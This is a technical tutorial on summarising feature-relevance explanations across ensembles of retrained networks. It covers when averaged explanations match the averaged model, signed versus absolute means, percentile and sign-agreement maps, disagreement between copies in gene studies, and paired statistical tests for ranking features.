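Ten copies of a network give ten relevance vectors for the same example, each with one number per input. The jet study reduced such a set to a mean and an error bar. People can read that mean as the relevance in a typical copy, or as the relevance in the ensemble's combined predictor, which averages the copies' outputs. Whether the mean matches one, both or neither of these depends on the explainer and the order of the steps.

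### When the average explanation explains the average network

An explainer is linear in the model if adding two networks' outputs also adds their relevances, and scaling an output scales its relevances. For such an explainer T,

$$T\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_m f_m\Big]=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m T[f_m]$$

where $f_m$ is the output of copy m. The average relevances are then exactly the relevances of the averaged network. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues prove this for gradients, for Integrated Gradients, and for the plain LRP rule in networks whose hidden neurons pass on positive sums and set negative ones to zero. In these networks, the plain rule amounts to multiplying each input by the slope of the output. The small network used earlier to illustrate LRP computes 8x₁ − x₂ in total. With inputs of 1 and 2, slope times input gives 8 and −2, the same relevances as the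 backward pass.

The equality saves memory because a program can explain the copies one by one and average the results. Explaining the averaged network directly requires holding every copy in memory at once.

Exact SHAP values are linear too. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) uses this to explain ensembles by explaining their members. For this to hold, the copies must share the same background examples and, if the program uses random sampling, the same random draws.

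The epsilon and alpha-beta rules depend on a network's wiring as well as on the function it computes, so the theorem does not cover them. However, adding a neuron that averages the copies' outputs joins them into one large network. With the plain rule at that neuron, copy m of M receives a relevance of $f_m/M$. For given activations, every LRP rule passes relevance down in fixed proportions, so each copy's input relevances are 1/M of their usual size, and summing them over the copies gives the average relevance. The equality therefore also holds for the jet study's mix of rules, before any normalization.

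All the relevances must refer to the same output. If nine copies predict default and one predicts repayment, explaining each copy's own prediction mixes reasons for default with reasons for repayment. Black and colleagues avoided this by explaining the class that most copies predicted, even in the copies that predicted another.

Ensembles of classifiers usually average probabilities, while explainers often start from raw scores, and this difference can change how the inputs rank. Suppose copy 1 has a raw score of 4x₁, copy 2 has a raw score of x₂, and both inputs are 1. The average raw score gives x₁ a relevance of 2.0 and x₂ a relevance of 0.5. The copies' probabilities are 0.982 and 0.731. Multiplying each input by the slope of the average probability gives 0.035 for x₁ and 0.098 for x₂, which reverses the order, because a probability of 0.982 hardly rises when the raw score does. Integrated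 Gradients with a reference of zero includes each probability's whole rise from 0.5 and gives 0.24 for x₁ and 0.12 for x₂, which keeps the order but halves the ratio.

Taking absolute values, ranking or scaling the relevances before averaging also breaks the equality, as did the jet study's division by each event's largest relevance. Suppose one copy gives two inputs relevances of 8 and 4, and another gives them 1 and 4. The averages are 4.5 and 4.0, so the first input ranks higher. If we first divide each copy's relevances by their maximum, the averages are 0.625 and 0.75, and the second input ranks higher. Scaling gives every copy equal weight, which is reasonable when copies differ mainly in the size of their raw scores, but the result no longer explains the ensemble's prediction.

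### Importance measured by loss

Some methods define an input's importance by how much worse the predictions get without it. LOCO (leave one covariate out) retrains the model without the input and measures the increase in average loss. Because loss is not linear in the prediction, averaging the copies' importances can give a different result from measuring the importance for the averaged network.

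For example, suppose the correct value is 10, the best possible prediction without income is 7, and the loss is the squared error. The true importance of income is then (10 − 7)² = 9. Two copies with income predict 8 and 12, so each has a loss of 4. Two copies without income predict 6 and 8, with losses of 16 and 4, or 10 on average. The average importance is 10 − 4 = 6. If we average the predictions first, we get 10 with income and 7 without it. The losses are then 0 and 9, which gives the correct importance of 9.

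Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, argue that the choice between averaging importances and averaging predictions matters most for flexible models such as neural networks. For these models, the error in LOCO comes mainly from excess risk, the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. Averaging the copies' predictions reduces excess risk, but averaging their importances does not. If the outputs of M copies have a pairwise correlation of ρ, averaging predictions multiplies the part of the error due to variation between copies by ρ + (1 − ρ)/M, which is 0.55 for ten copies with a correlation of 0.5. It does not remove errors that all copies share.

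On three simulated problems, each repeated with 100 seeds, measuring LOCO on the ensemble gave more accurate importances than measuring it on each member and averaging the results. The averaged importances sometimes varied less between datasets, but they had a larger bias, so they can cluster tightly around a wrong value.

Paillard and colleagues also predicted the body mass index of 46,382 people from proteins in their blood, using ten boosted-tree models. The ensemble explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for the average member. Averaging the members' importances gave error bars that largely overlapped zero for two proteins with a known link to fat mass, whereas the ensemble gave clearer estimates. Ensembles of nearly identical copies would probably benefit less, because these members differed in their settings as well as their data, and the ensemble was much more accurate than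 its average member.

Choosing between combining the copies' relevances and explaining their ensemble mattered little for methods that scramble an input to one fixed model, because the excess risk largely cancels when one subtracts the losses with and without scrambling. Where the choice does matter, explaining the ensemble gives only one value and no spread, so an error bar requires several ensembles.

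### Signed and absolute averages

Suppose nine of ten copies give income a relevance of +0.30 and one gives it −0.30. The signed mean is 0.24, with a spread of 0.19. No copy has a relevance of 0.24, but if the explainer is linear, 0.24 is the correct relevance for the averaged network. The mean absolute relevance is 0.30 with a spread of zero, which matches the size of the relevance in every copy but doesn't show that one copy has the opposite sign.

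The table compares these copies with ten others whose relevances are evenly spaced from −0.04 to 0.52. The percentiles use linear interpolation between neighboring values.

| Summary | Nine at +0.30, one at −0.30 | Evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean and s | 0.24 ± 0.19 | 0.24 ± 0.19 |
| Mean absolute relevance and s | 0.30 ± 0 | 0.25 ± 0.18 |
| s divided by the signed mean | 0.79 | 0.79 |
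| Median | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 5th and 95th percentiles | −0.03 and 0.30 | −0.01 and 0.49 |
| Copies with positive relevance | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Both sets have the same signed mean, spread and number of positive copies. But in the first set one copy reverses the role of income, while in the second the copies differ mostly in how large that role is.

Reporting both the signed mean and the mean absolute relevance makes cancellation easy to detect. The size of the signed mean divided by the mean absolute relevance is 1 if all copies agree on the sign and 0 if positive and negative relevances cancel completely. Here the ratio is 0.8. For an average over many examples, it is best to calculate the ratio for each example first, because an input can correctly count for one applicant and against another.

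Another drawback of averaging absolute relevances is that noise cannot cancel. If an input's relevance is normally distributed around zero across copies, with a standard deviation of 0.10, its absolute relevance has a mean of about 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.06. Training more copies does not bring that mean closer to zero. This makes it harder to interpret the small image relevances in the artificial-jet experiment, where Agarwal and colleagues summed the absolute relevances of 256 pixels.

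### Ratios, percentiles and signs

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro divide the spread by the mean to get the coefficient of variation. For the four loan networks whose income relevances averaged 0.36, the coefficient is 0.0455/0.360 = 0.13. It has no units, so it can be used to compare explainers with different scales. It also corrects for large relevances tending to vary more.

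Their experiments show why a map of the spread alone can mislead. They deleted pixels from images of trucks, starting with the highest values in the explanation, and measured the area under the curve of the predicted class score. A lower area means the deleted pixels mattered more. For ensembles explained with guided backpropagation, a gradient method, the area was 0.62 when they ordered the pixels by the mean map and 0.59 when they ordered them by the spread map. The spread was apparently high on many of the same pixels as the mean, so a bright spot on the spread map isn't necessarily an unusually uncertain part of the explanation.

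The coefficient of variation becomes unstable when the mean is close to zero. An input with a mean of 0.001 and a spread of 0.01 has a coefficient of 10, although it hardly matters in any copy. The coefficient can also be negative when relevances are signed. It therefore makes sense to divide by the absolute value of the mean and to leave out inputs with negligible relevance.

#### Percentile maps

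In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues calculate percentiles of each pixel's relevance across the sampled networks. If a pixel's relevance is positive at the 5th percentile, it is positive in at least 95% of those networks. In a photograph that a network had classified as a castle, ordinary LRP gave positive relevance to both the castle and a lamppost, but only the castle stayed positive at the 5th percentile. For handwritten digits, the median map was hard to tell apart from the ordinary LRP map. The samples came from dropout, so they show less variation than retraining might.

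*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* includes a test with 100 separately trained networks. The images showed handwritten digits on unrelated photographs, so the relevance should have fallen on the digit.

| Map | Share of positive relevance on the digit | AUC for separating digit from background |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.9999 | 0.16 |
| Mean | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 95th percentile | 0.77 | 0.88 |

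The few pixels that stay positive at the 5th percentile are almost all on the digit. The 95th percentile covers more of the digit but also includes more of the background. The 5th percentile's AUC of 0.16 is worse than guessing, which makes sense if the copies disagree most about the digit's pixels. For a roughly normal distribution, the 5th percentile is the mean minus 1.64 standard deviations, so a large standard deviation gives much of the digit lower values than the background at the 5th percentile and higher values at the 95th.

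The best percentile depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. In finding cancer cells in lung tissue, the AUC rose from 0.60 at the 1st percentile to 0.72 at the 99th, compared with 0.66 for the mean. Bykov and colleagues suggest high percentiles for screening, where missing a tumor is worse than a false alarm, and low percentiles for finding the areas where the model is most certain.

Even when the copies agree on which features are relevant, those features may be a bad reason for the prediction. For example, a network that recognized horses had learned to use a watermark that appeared on many horse photographs, and the watermark was still highly relevant at the 5th percentile of the copies' relevances.

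Extreme percentiles also need many copies. With ten, the 5th percentile lies between the two lowest values and depends on the interpolation rule. To conclude with 95% confidence that an input has positive relevance in at least 95% of all possible copies, one would need to train 59 copies and find positive relevance in every one, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A percentile map can also combine pixels from different copies into a pattern that no single copy shows.

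#### Sign agreement

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Clare, Sonnewald and colleagues colored a location on the ocean map only if a variable's relevance had the same sign at the 25th and 75th percentiles, which requires about three quarters of the sampled networks to agree on the sign. White areas could mean that the sign was uncertain or that the variable contributed nothing, so a separate map of the relevance's size is needed to distinguish the two.

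The sign of a relevance can be uncertain even when the prediction has low uncertainty. The predictions for one of the six types of ocean circulation had low uncertainty, but the relevance of the north–south slope of the sea level changed from negative to positive between the two percentiles.

With few copies, agreement by a three-quarters majority is weak evidence. If the sign in each copy were a coin toss, at least three of four copies would agree on the sign 62.5% of the time, and at least eight of ten would agree 11% of the time. Reporting the count, such as "9 of 10 positive," is therefore better than reporting only whether an input met the threshold. Rankings can be combined in a similar way, by keeping only the orderings that every copy supports.

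### Averages that match no model

A combined list of the most relevant inputs may not match any single copy's list, even if each input on it appears in most of them. If the top two inputs are A and B in one copy, B and C in another, and A and C in a third, each input appears in two of the three lists, but no list contains all three inputs.

In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail studied this problem in research that uses models to find genes related to cancer. Researchers in this field often average relevances over many models and report the top genes for further study. Bensmail measured how many of the reported genes appeared in the top list of the closest single model. To compare whole explanations, Bensmail used cosine similarity:

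$$c(R,R')=\frac{\sum_i R_iR'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i R_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i R_i'^2}}$$

This is 1 if two relevance vectors are proportional, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if one is the other with all signs reversed. It ignores the overall size of the relevances.

#### Changing only the seed

The main task was to distinguish tumors from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes. Bensmail split the data in 100 ways and trained 100 boosted-tree models on each split, varying only the seed. The models' SHAP explanations had an average similarity of 0.984 within a split, and no pair fell below 0.893, so averaging is a good way to summarize the explanations of such models.

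Neural networks trained in the same way also had a high average similarity, 0.857, but in 95 of the 100 splits at least one pair had a negative similarity. The lowest similarity was −0.958. In 79 splits, a clustering method found a second group of two to seven networks, about three on average, whose relevances pointed largely in the opposite direction to the majority's. The networks in these smaller groups had an accuracy of 98.64%, against 98.73% for the majority.

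If 3% of copies reverse the sign of every relevance and are otherwise identical to the rest, the signed mean falls by only 6%, while the spread is about a third of each relevance. A set of four copies has an 11% chance of including at least one reversed copy, and a single reversed copy halves the set's signed mean.

The reversal may come from which output SHAP explained rather than from a difference in how the networks classify. These networks had two raw scores, one for each class, and SHAP explained only the score for class 1. Adding the same function of the inputs to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the relevances completely. With LIME, which explained the probability, there was only one group in every split. Explaining the difference between the two raw scores would remove this ambiguity, because anything added to both cancels.

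#### The search grid chooses the genes

Bensmail also trained 10,000 logistic regression models, using 100 strengths of a penalty on squared weights for each of the 100 data splits. Logistic regression is a linear classifier that has a single best solution with this penalty, so the models within a split differed only because of the penalty. Strongly penalized models were 0.21 percentage points more accurate on average than weakly penalized ones, but the two groups emphasized different genes. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 for strongly penalized models in 73 splits and for weakly penalized models in none, while CCK was among the top 50 for strongly penalized models in 2 splits and for weakly penalized models in 87.

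Bensmail then simulated researchers who each drew ten splits, tried ten penalties on each split, scaled the signed relevance vectors to the same length, and averaged them. The setting C is the inverse of the penalty's strength. The last two columns show, for LIME, how many of the genes found reliably at only one end of the range of C reached the reported top 50.

| Center of the grid (C) | C of the closest single model | Genes from the strongest penalties (11) | Genes from weak penalties (4) |
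|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0071 | 43% | 59% |
| 1 | 0.033 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 16% | 100% |

The averaged list depends on which penalties the researcher tried. Across 350 simulated researchers, the rank correlation between the center of the penalty grid and the penalty of the model closest to the averaged list was 0.92. With a typical grid from 0.01 to 10, the list shared 41 of its 50 genes with the closest model. HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 simulated reports, because only one of the ten grid points fell among the strongest penalties and the other models outweighed it in the average.

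This could affect which genes a laboratory investigates. Bensmail removed the 25 genes common to both ends and chose ten candidates from each report. On average, grids centered at 0.01 and 10 shared only 2.4 candidates, although the average accuracy of their models differed by 0.06 percentage points.

Averaging also produced new combinations of genes. In 43 of 50 simulations with the typical grid, the reported list covered the distinctive genes of both ends better than the explanation from any of the 100 averaged models. The models' accuracy is not direct evidence about such a combination, because no tested model had it as its explanation.

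Selecting genes by how often they appear in the models' top 50 did not solve the problem. A threshold of 30% kept 46% of the genes specific to the strongest penalties, compared with 36% for an average list of the same length. A threshold of 70% left only 24 genes, none of them specific to the strongest penalties. All 24 appeared together in a single model, so stricter selection made the list more coherent but removed the genes that distinguished the models.

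These simulations show what happens when researchers average over a grid of penalties. Choosing one penalty by cross-validation and then varying only the seed would give a narrower set of models, though the chosen penalty would still affect the results for the genes. Bensmail did not measure how often realistic model selection picks a penalty at either end of the grid. The cause is also uncertain. Compressing the genes into 50 or 100 uncorrelated components made the explanations nearly identical, which suggests that correlated genes matter, but the compression also discarded most of the other information.

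#### A rebuilt biomarker study

The results were much worse when Bensmail rebuilt a published workflow for predicting whether tumors resist radiation, using data on 915 tumors and 22,835 genes. Bensmail refitted the model on 20 resamples of the patients, and the AUCs ranged from 0.745 to 0.883. On average, two refits shared only about nine of their top 50 genes. The cosine similarity between pairs of refits averaged 0.018 and was negative for 49% of the pairs.

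Following the original study's convention, Bensmail averaged absolute SHAP values and took the top 50 genes. This list was Bensmail's reconstruction, not the panel that the original researchers published. The closest refit's top 50 contained 23 of the listed genes. On average, each listed gene appeared in the top 50 of 7.4 of the 20 refits, and no gene appeared in all 20. With signed averaging, the closest refit contained only 15.

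Because each refit had its own test patients, the disagreement could have come from explaining different people. To check, Bensmail measured the overlap between top-50 gene lists, dividing the number of shared genes by the number of distinct genes across both lists. The overlap was 0.887 when one refit was explained on two separate groups of 40 patients and 0.108 when two refits were explained on the same 40 patients, so the disagreement came from the models. A version of the data processed by a different group gave similar results.

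When the list from each refit grew from 50 to 500 genes, the overlap between pairs rose from 0.099 to 0.577, but the share of the averaged list that the closest refit contained fell from 46% to 28%. Longer lists can overlap more because of their length alone, so a higher overlap does not by itself mean that the refits agree on which genes matter most.

### Looking at the copies before averaging them

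Bensmail recommends checking whether the copies support a single summary before reporting one. M copies form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so ten copies give 45 pairwise similarities, which fit in a small grid of colored squares. A second plot can show the most relevant inputs, with one dot per copy. Neither plot requires further training. If the copies differ in a setting such as the penalty, sorting them by that setting makes gradual changes visible.

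| What the plots show | Example | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs are similar | Boosted trees | Mean and spread for each input |
| Most pairs are similar, but a few copies point the other way | Neural networks | Each group's mean and its share of the copies |
| Similarity changes with a setting | Logistic regression | Separate means for different settings, and the full grid |
| Most pairs have little in common | Radiation study | The disagreement, without a ranking of single inputs |

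When a few copies give relevances of the opposite sign to the rest, the first step is to check that all the relevances refer to the same output. If the signs still differ when they do, leaving those copies out would make the error bars too small.

The average similarity can hide disagreement, as it does for the minority of neural networks with reversed relevances, so the lowest similarity and the full set of pairs are more informative. No similarity threshold indicates agreement in every case. Among the four copies with duplicate income entries, copy 1 had relevances of 0.8 and 0.2 and copy 2 had 0.3 and 0.7. Their similarity is 0.61 even though they rank the inputs in opposite orders, because vectors with only positive entries can't have a negative similarity. Comparing the explanations of different examples within one copy, as Black and colleagues did, provides a useful baseline.

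Clustering can help when there are too many copies to inspect. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov and colleagues grouped the explanations of one image of trousers into seven clusters and showed each cluster's mean and size. But the number of clusters can be misleading. Bensmail's clustering method found two groups on average even when the labels were shuffled and there was nothing real to learn. In another test, with two interchangeable inputs, it found five groups that differed only in how they divided the relevance between the two. The copies covered a continuous range of splits, which a plot of one input's relevance against the other's would show.

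## Deciding whether a difference is meaningful

Agarwal and colleagues advise against trusting a difference between two relevances if the error bars, which are close to ±s, cover it. This rule is sensible for a claim about one trained network. But people who compare two bars in a chart often want to know which average is higher, and for that they need the standard error. A rule based on s doesn't account for the number of copies, so with enough copies, readers who follow it will dismiss well-established differences.

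### Which uncertainty to use

| Comparison | Uncertainty of the difference | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Average relevance of two features in the same M copies | $s_D/\sqrt{M}$ | M − 1 |
| Average relevance of one feature in two architectures | $\sqrt{s_1^2/M_1+s_2^2/M_2}$ | At most M₁ + M₂ − 2 |
| One new copy against an ensemble of M copies | $s\sqrt{1+1/M}$ | M − 1 |

Dividing the difference by its uncertainty gives a t value. The degrees of freedom determine which t distribution turns this into a p-value, the probability of getting a t value at least this far from zero if there were no true difference. With fewer degrees of freedom, the t value has to be larger to give the same p-value.

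Each copy in an ensemble gives a value for both features, so the values are paired, and $s_D$ is the spread across copies of the difference between them. For a claim about which feature will rank higher in a single future copy, the relevant uncertainty is $s_D$, not the standard error.

Two architectures have separate ensembles, so their copies are not paired by default. Training both architectures on the same resampled datasets pairs the copies, and the first row of the table then applies. Using the same seeds does not pair them, because a seed produces unrelated weights in networks of different shapes. The relevances also need to be on the same scale, which may require using the same explainer and normalization for both architectures.

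For a new copy, the uncertainty includes the full spread as well as the uncertainty of the ensemble's average.

### A worked example

Suppose four copies give features A and B the following relevances.

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Mean | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.056 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.039 |
| A − B | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.095 |

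With error bars of ±s, A runs from 0.344 to 0.456 and B from 0.281 to 0.359, so the bars overlap. The paired difference has a standard error of 0.095/√4 = 0.047, which gives t = 1.69 and p ≈ 0.19. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from −0.07 to 0.23. Because this interval includes zero, these four copies are not enough to tell which feature has the higher average relevance.

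If we wrongly treat the two features as independent, the standard error falls to 0.034, t rises to 2.34 and p drops to about 0.06. The evidence looks stronger only because we ignored the correlation of −0.99 between the two relevances. A's relevance is high in the copies where B's is low, as happens when two inputs can substitute for each other. This calculation would be correct if the four values for B were instead the relevances of feature A in a second architecture.

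Now suppose we had 16 copies with the same means and spreads. The ±s error bars would be the same and would still overlap. But the standard error of the paired difference would be 0.024, so t would be 3.37 and p about 0.004. If we relied on the overlap rule, we would dismiss the difference despite strong evidence for it.

The order is still unreliable in a single copy. If the differences follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.095, about 20% of copies rank B above A. Training more copies makes us surer of the average order but does not change that percentage.

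Suppose a newly trained copy gives A a relevance of 0.50. This differs from the mean of the original four copies by 0.10, and the uncertainty of that difference is 0.056 × √1.25 = 0.063, so p ≈ 0.21 and the difference is not significant. Using the standard error of 0.028 instead would give p ≈ 0.04 and wrongly suggest that the new copy is unusual. With only four original copies, the new relevance would have to fall outside the range from 0.20 to 0.60 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

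Pairing can also strengthen the evidence. Suppose a third feature, C, has relevances of 0.38, 0.32, 0.42 and 0.32 in the same four copies. Its mean is 0.36, and its error bar overlaps most of A's. But A exceeds C by 0.03 to 0.05 in every copy, so a paired test gives t = 9.8 and p ≈ 0.002. A test that treated the two sets of relevances as independent would give p ≈ 0.32. The relevances of two features can rise and fall together when some copies have larger raw scores than others.

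### What overlapping bars can show

*A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists as a common error the belief that a difference is not significant if two confidence intervals overlap. The simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values* show that requiring no overlap is a strict test for independent samples. In one typical case, 95% intervals for two samples from the same kind of population overlapped 99.5% of the time, so requiring no overlap amounts to a test with an error rate of about 0.5%, not 5%. In almost all scenarios, 84% intervals came closest to a 5% test.

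With four copies, an error bar of ±s happens to be roughly an 86% confidence interval for the mean. If two separate ensembles of four copies have equal spreads and their bars just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.03, so checking whether the bars overlap works tolerably well. With 16 copies in each ensemble, bars that just touch correspond to a p-value of a few in a million, so the same check is far stricter.

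For two features in the same copies, the rule can also be too lenient. The spread of their difference is at most the sum of their two spreads, reaching that limit when one relevance rises exactly as the other falls. If the bars do not touch, the difference exceeds this sum, so the paired t value must be greater than √M. With four copies, that guarantees only t > 2, and p could be as high as 0.14. With seven or more copies, √M is larger than the t value needed for p < 0.05, so the difference is always significant at that level if bars of ±s do not touch. If the bars overlap, the difference may or may not be significant, whatever the number of copies.

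Plotting the standard error instead does not solve the problem. According to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, the mean plus or minus its standard error is a 68% interval in large samples but only a 58% interval with three values. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* gives the rule of thumb that two means differ significantly if they are more than about three standard errors apart, provided the groups are independent, have at least ten measurements each and have similar standard errors. For two features with a correlation of −1, the required distance is more than four standard errors, and for a correlation of 0.9 it is about one. Plotting the paired differences, with a confidence interval for each, makes such rules unnecessary.

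### The paired test with few copies and many features

Caraker and colleagues recommend this paired comparison under the name Z-test. For features j and k, they calculate

$$Z_{jk}=\frac{|\bar R_j-\bar R_k|}{s_D/\sqrt{M}}$$

and treat the ranking as unreliable if Z is below 1.96. They suggest running the test on five models.

Z is the absolute value of the paired t statistic, but the threshold of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which applies when we know the true spread. With few copies, s_D is sometimes much too small by chance, which makes Z too large. The table shows the correct threshold and the effect of using 1.96 instead. The last column gives the share of single copies that reverse the average order when Z is exactly 1.96, assuming the differences are normally distributed with the estimated mean and spread.

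| Copies | t value for p = 0.05 | Error rate with 1.96 | Copies that reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.18 | 14% | 16% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 12% | 19% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 8% | 27% |
| 25 | 2.06 | 6% | 35% |

Caraker and colleagues misinterpret a high Z. They conclude that a pair with Z of at least 1.96 has a flip rate of at most about 2.5% and therefore a stable ranking. But their own formula for the flip rate, Φ(−Z/√M), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, gives the much larger values in the last column. A flip rate of 2.5% requires a Z of 1.96√M, which is 4.4 for five copies and 9.8 for 25.

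Their results for boosted trees on the tumor data agree better with the formula than with the conclusion. The order of about 160 pairs flipped more than 10% of the time, but the Z-test flagged only 47 of them. The test had no false positives, so a low Z reliably indicated an unstable order, but a high Z did not reliably mean that the order from a single model could be trusted.

Dividing the average difference by $s_D$, without the factor √M, is a better guide to single copies. Caraker and colleagues checked this on 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets. When the ratio was between 0.5 and 1, as in the example of A and B, the order flipped 22.9% of the time, and the formula predicted 22.7%. All 228 pairs with a ratio above 1.96 had flip rates below 5%. For ratios below 0.5, the formula predicted 40% but the observed rate was 18%, so it can exaggerate how unstable very close pairs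 are.

The formula assumes a roughly normal distribution. That was reasonable for the boosted trees, where a test found no clear departure from normality in 412 of 435 pairs. If the retrained copies fall into two groups, it is safer to count how many rank each feature first.

Testing many pairs of features produces false positives. Thirty features form 435 pairs, and even if no pair truly differed, about 22 would pass a 5% test. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 435 pairs, it requires t values of about 27 with four copies of the network and 4.6 with 25, so a difference measured with a small ensemble has almost no chance of passing.

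A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the reported differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the 435 p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 × k/435. It then reports the k pairs with the smallest p-values. Its guarantee depends on how the tests are related, and tests of pairs that share a feature are not independent.

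Making fewer comparisons often helps more than changing the correction. Checking whether income matters more than age takes only one test, provided someone chose that comparison before seeing the relevances. Looking at the ranking first and then testing only its largest gap brings back the multiple-comparisons problem. One could instead choose the pairs using one set of retrained copies and test them on another.

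### Orders that every good model shares

The paired test can show that one feature is more important than another on average, even when many copies rank them the other way. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter standard, ranking one feature above another only if all models with good performance agree. Otherwise the two features are incomparable. The result is a partial order, which a diagram can show with arrows from more to less important features and no arrow between incomparable ones.

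Laberge and colleagues illustrate the idea with five neural networks trained on artificial data with four inputs. The first two inputs play symmetric roles, the third has a smaller effect, and the fourth has none. All five networks predicted well, with typical errors of 0.47 to 0.62 for a target whose standard deviation was 4.91. The average relevances at the point they explained were as follows.

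| Input | Average relevance | Standard deviation | Mean rank (3 is highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 4.65 | 0.68 | 2.8 |
| x₁ | 3.90 | 0.58 | 2.2 |
| x₃ | 2.23 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| x₄ | −0.15 | 0.35 | 0.0 |

Both averages put x₂ above x₁, although the correct answer is a tie. Four networks ranked them in this order and one reversed it. That network had the second-lowest error of the five, so there was no reason to discard it. The partial order leaves x₁ and x₂ incomparable, places both above x₃, and places x₃ above x₄.

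Laberge and colleagues argue that rank agreement gives too optimistic a picture here, and that variance gives too pessimistic a picture because x₁ and x₂ have high variances even though they always rank above x₃. The first criticism is convincing, since a measure of rank agreement gave x₁ and x₂ a score of 0.87 out of 1. The second is weaker, because the error bars of x₁ and x₂ overlap each other but not that of x₃, so comparing them would give the same partial order.

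Laberge and colleagues prove that every relation in the partial order also appears in the rankings by average relevance and by mean rank. For features with positive relevance in every model, the result for average relevance holds because if A exceeds B in every model, A's average must exceed B's. The partial order is therefore consistent with the usual rankings but leaves out the parts on which good models disagree.

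Their method finds the consensus among all models whose error on the training data is below a chosen limit, without training each one. It covers linear and additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not neural networks. With networks, one can check only the copies one has trained. If 20% of all possible copies reverse a pair, the chance that every copy in an ensemble agrees on the order is 41% with four copies, 11% with ten and 0.4% with 25. More copies therefore make the average order more certain but leave fewer relations in the partial order.

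In the worked example, copy 2 gives feature A a relevance of 0.35 and feature B 0.36, so the two are incomparable however many more copies we train. With 16 copies, we could correctly report both that A has the higher average relevance and that good copies order the two differently. We need to fix the limit for good performance in advance, because a single poor copy can remove a relation.

### Copies are the unit of evidence

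A study that explains the predictions for 1,000 loan applicants in each of four retrained copies of a network has 4,000 relevances for every feature. Using 4,000 as the sample size would make the standard error far too small for a claim about how such networks behave in general. *Guidelines for selecting variability measure in limited-size ANOVA experiments* uses a convention that suits this case, defining sample size as the number of replicates (here, the four copies) rather than the number of observations within each group.

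With M copies and N examples, the variance of an average difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D)=\frac{\sigma_c^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{ce}^2}{MN}$$

Here σ_c describes differences between copies that affect all examples, σ_e describes differences between examples that affect all copies, and σ_ce describes the rest. Adding examples reduces the σ_e and σ_ce terms but not the σ_c term.

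Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, compared two versions of Grad-CAM on networks that predict where a person is looking. The standard version explains the sum of the network's raw outputs, while the new one accounts for how those outputs turn into a direction. For each version, they deleted the 10% of pixels with the highest relevance and measured how far the predicted direction moved. A larger movement suggests that the explainer found pixels the prediction depended on.

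Over five copies of the network and 2,996 images, the new version moved the prediction by 6.50° and the standard one by 4.52°. Resampling the images gave a 95% interval of 1.88° to 2.07° for the difference. The difference had a standard deviation of 0.47° across the five copies, which gives an interval of about 1.4° to 2.6°, roughly six times as wide. Both intervals are above zero, so in this case both support the new version.

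The two intervals led to different conclusions when 90% of the pixels were deleted. The standard version was ahead by 0.35°, and resampling the images gave an interval of 0.32° to 0.39°, well above zero, but the test over copies gave p = 0.42. Resampling the images gave a precise estimate of how these five networks behaved on average, but the networks differed so much that a new set of five could easily favor the other version.

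The same thing happened with a larger network, ResNet50, that predicts the orientation of objects. The new version was ahead by 7.5° on average, and resampling 4,886 images gave an interval of 7.2° to 7.9°. The new version was ahead by 6° to 19° in four of the five copies, but the standard version was ahead by 2° in the other. The test over copies gave p = 0.094, with a corresponding interval of about −2° to 17°. Bin Zaqy and Bent call this comparison inconclusive.

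A single copy can also exaggerate an effect. In the gaze task, an earlier comparison on one network showed an average improvement of 23% across all deletion levels. In the five later copies, the improvement ranged from 5.2% to 22.5%. Testing more images on the first network could not have revealed that it was unusually favorable.

Resampling examples is still the right approach for a claim about how one fixed network treats future applicants on average. A claim about future networks and future applicants should include the uncertainty from both retraining and resampling.

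### Recent comparisons of jet classifiers

Physicists now often account for variation between retrainings when they compare the accuracy of jet classifiers. *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (2024) trained each of six networks ten times on the same data, varying the initial weights and the batches. It combined the standard error over the ten trainings with the uncertainty from 100 resamples of the test jets by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

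The best network, ParticleNet, had an AUC of 0.9614 ± 0.0005, and the next best had 0.9502 ± 0.0004. The gap is about 17 times its combined uncertainty, so ParticleNet is almost certainly better on average in this setup. Two networks at the bottom of the list had AUCs of 0.894 ± 0.001 and 0.872 ± 0.006, a gap of about 3.6 times its uncertainty. If most of the uncertainty comes from training, the spread between single trainings is √10 times as large, or about 0.019 for the weaker network. If each network were trained once, the weaker one would then beat the other about one time in eight.

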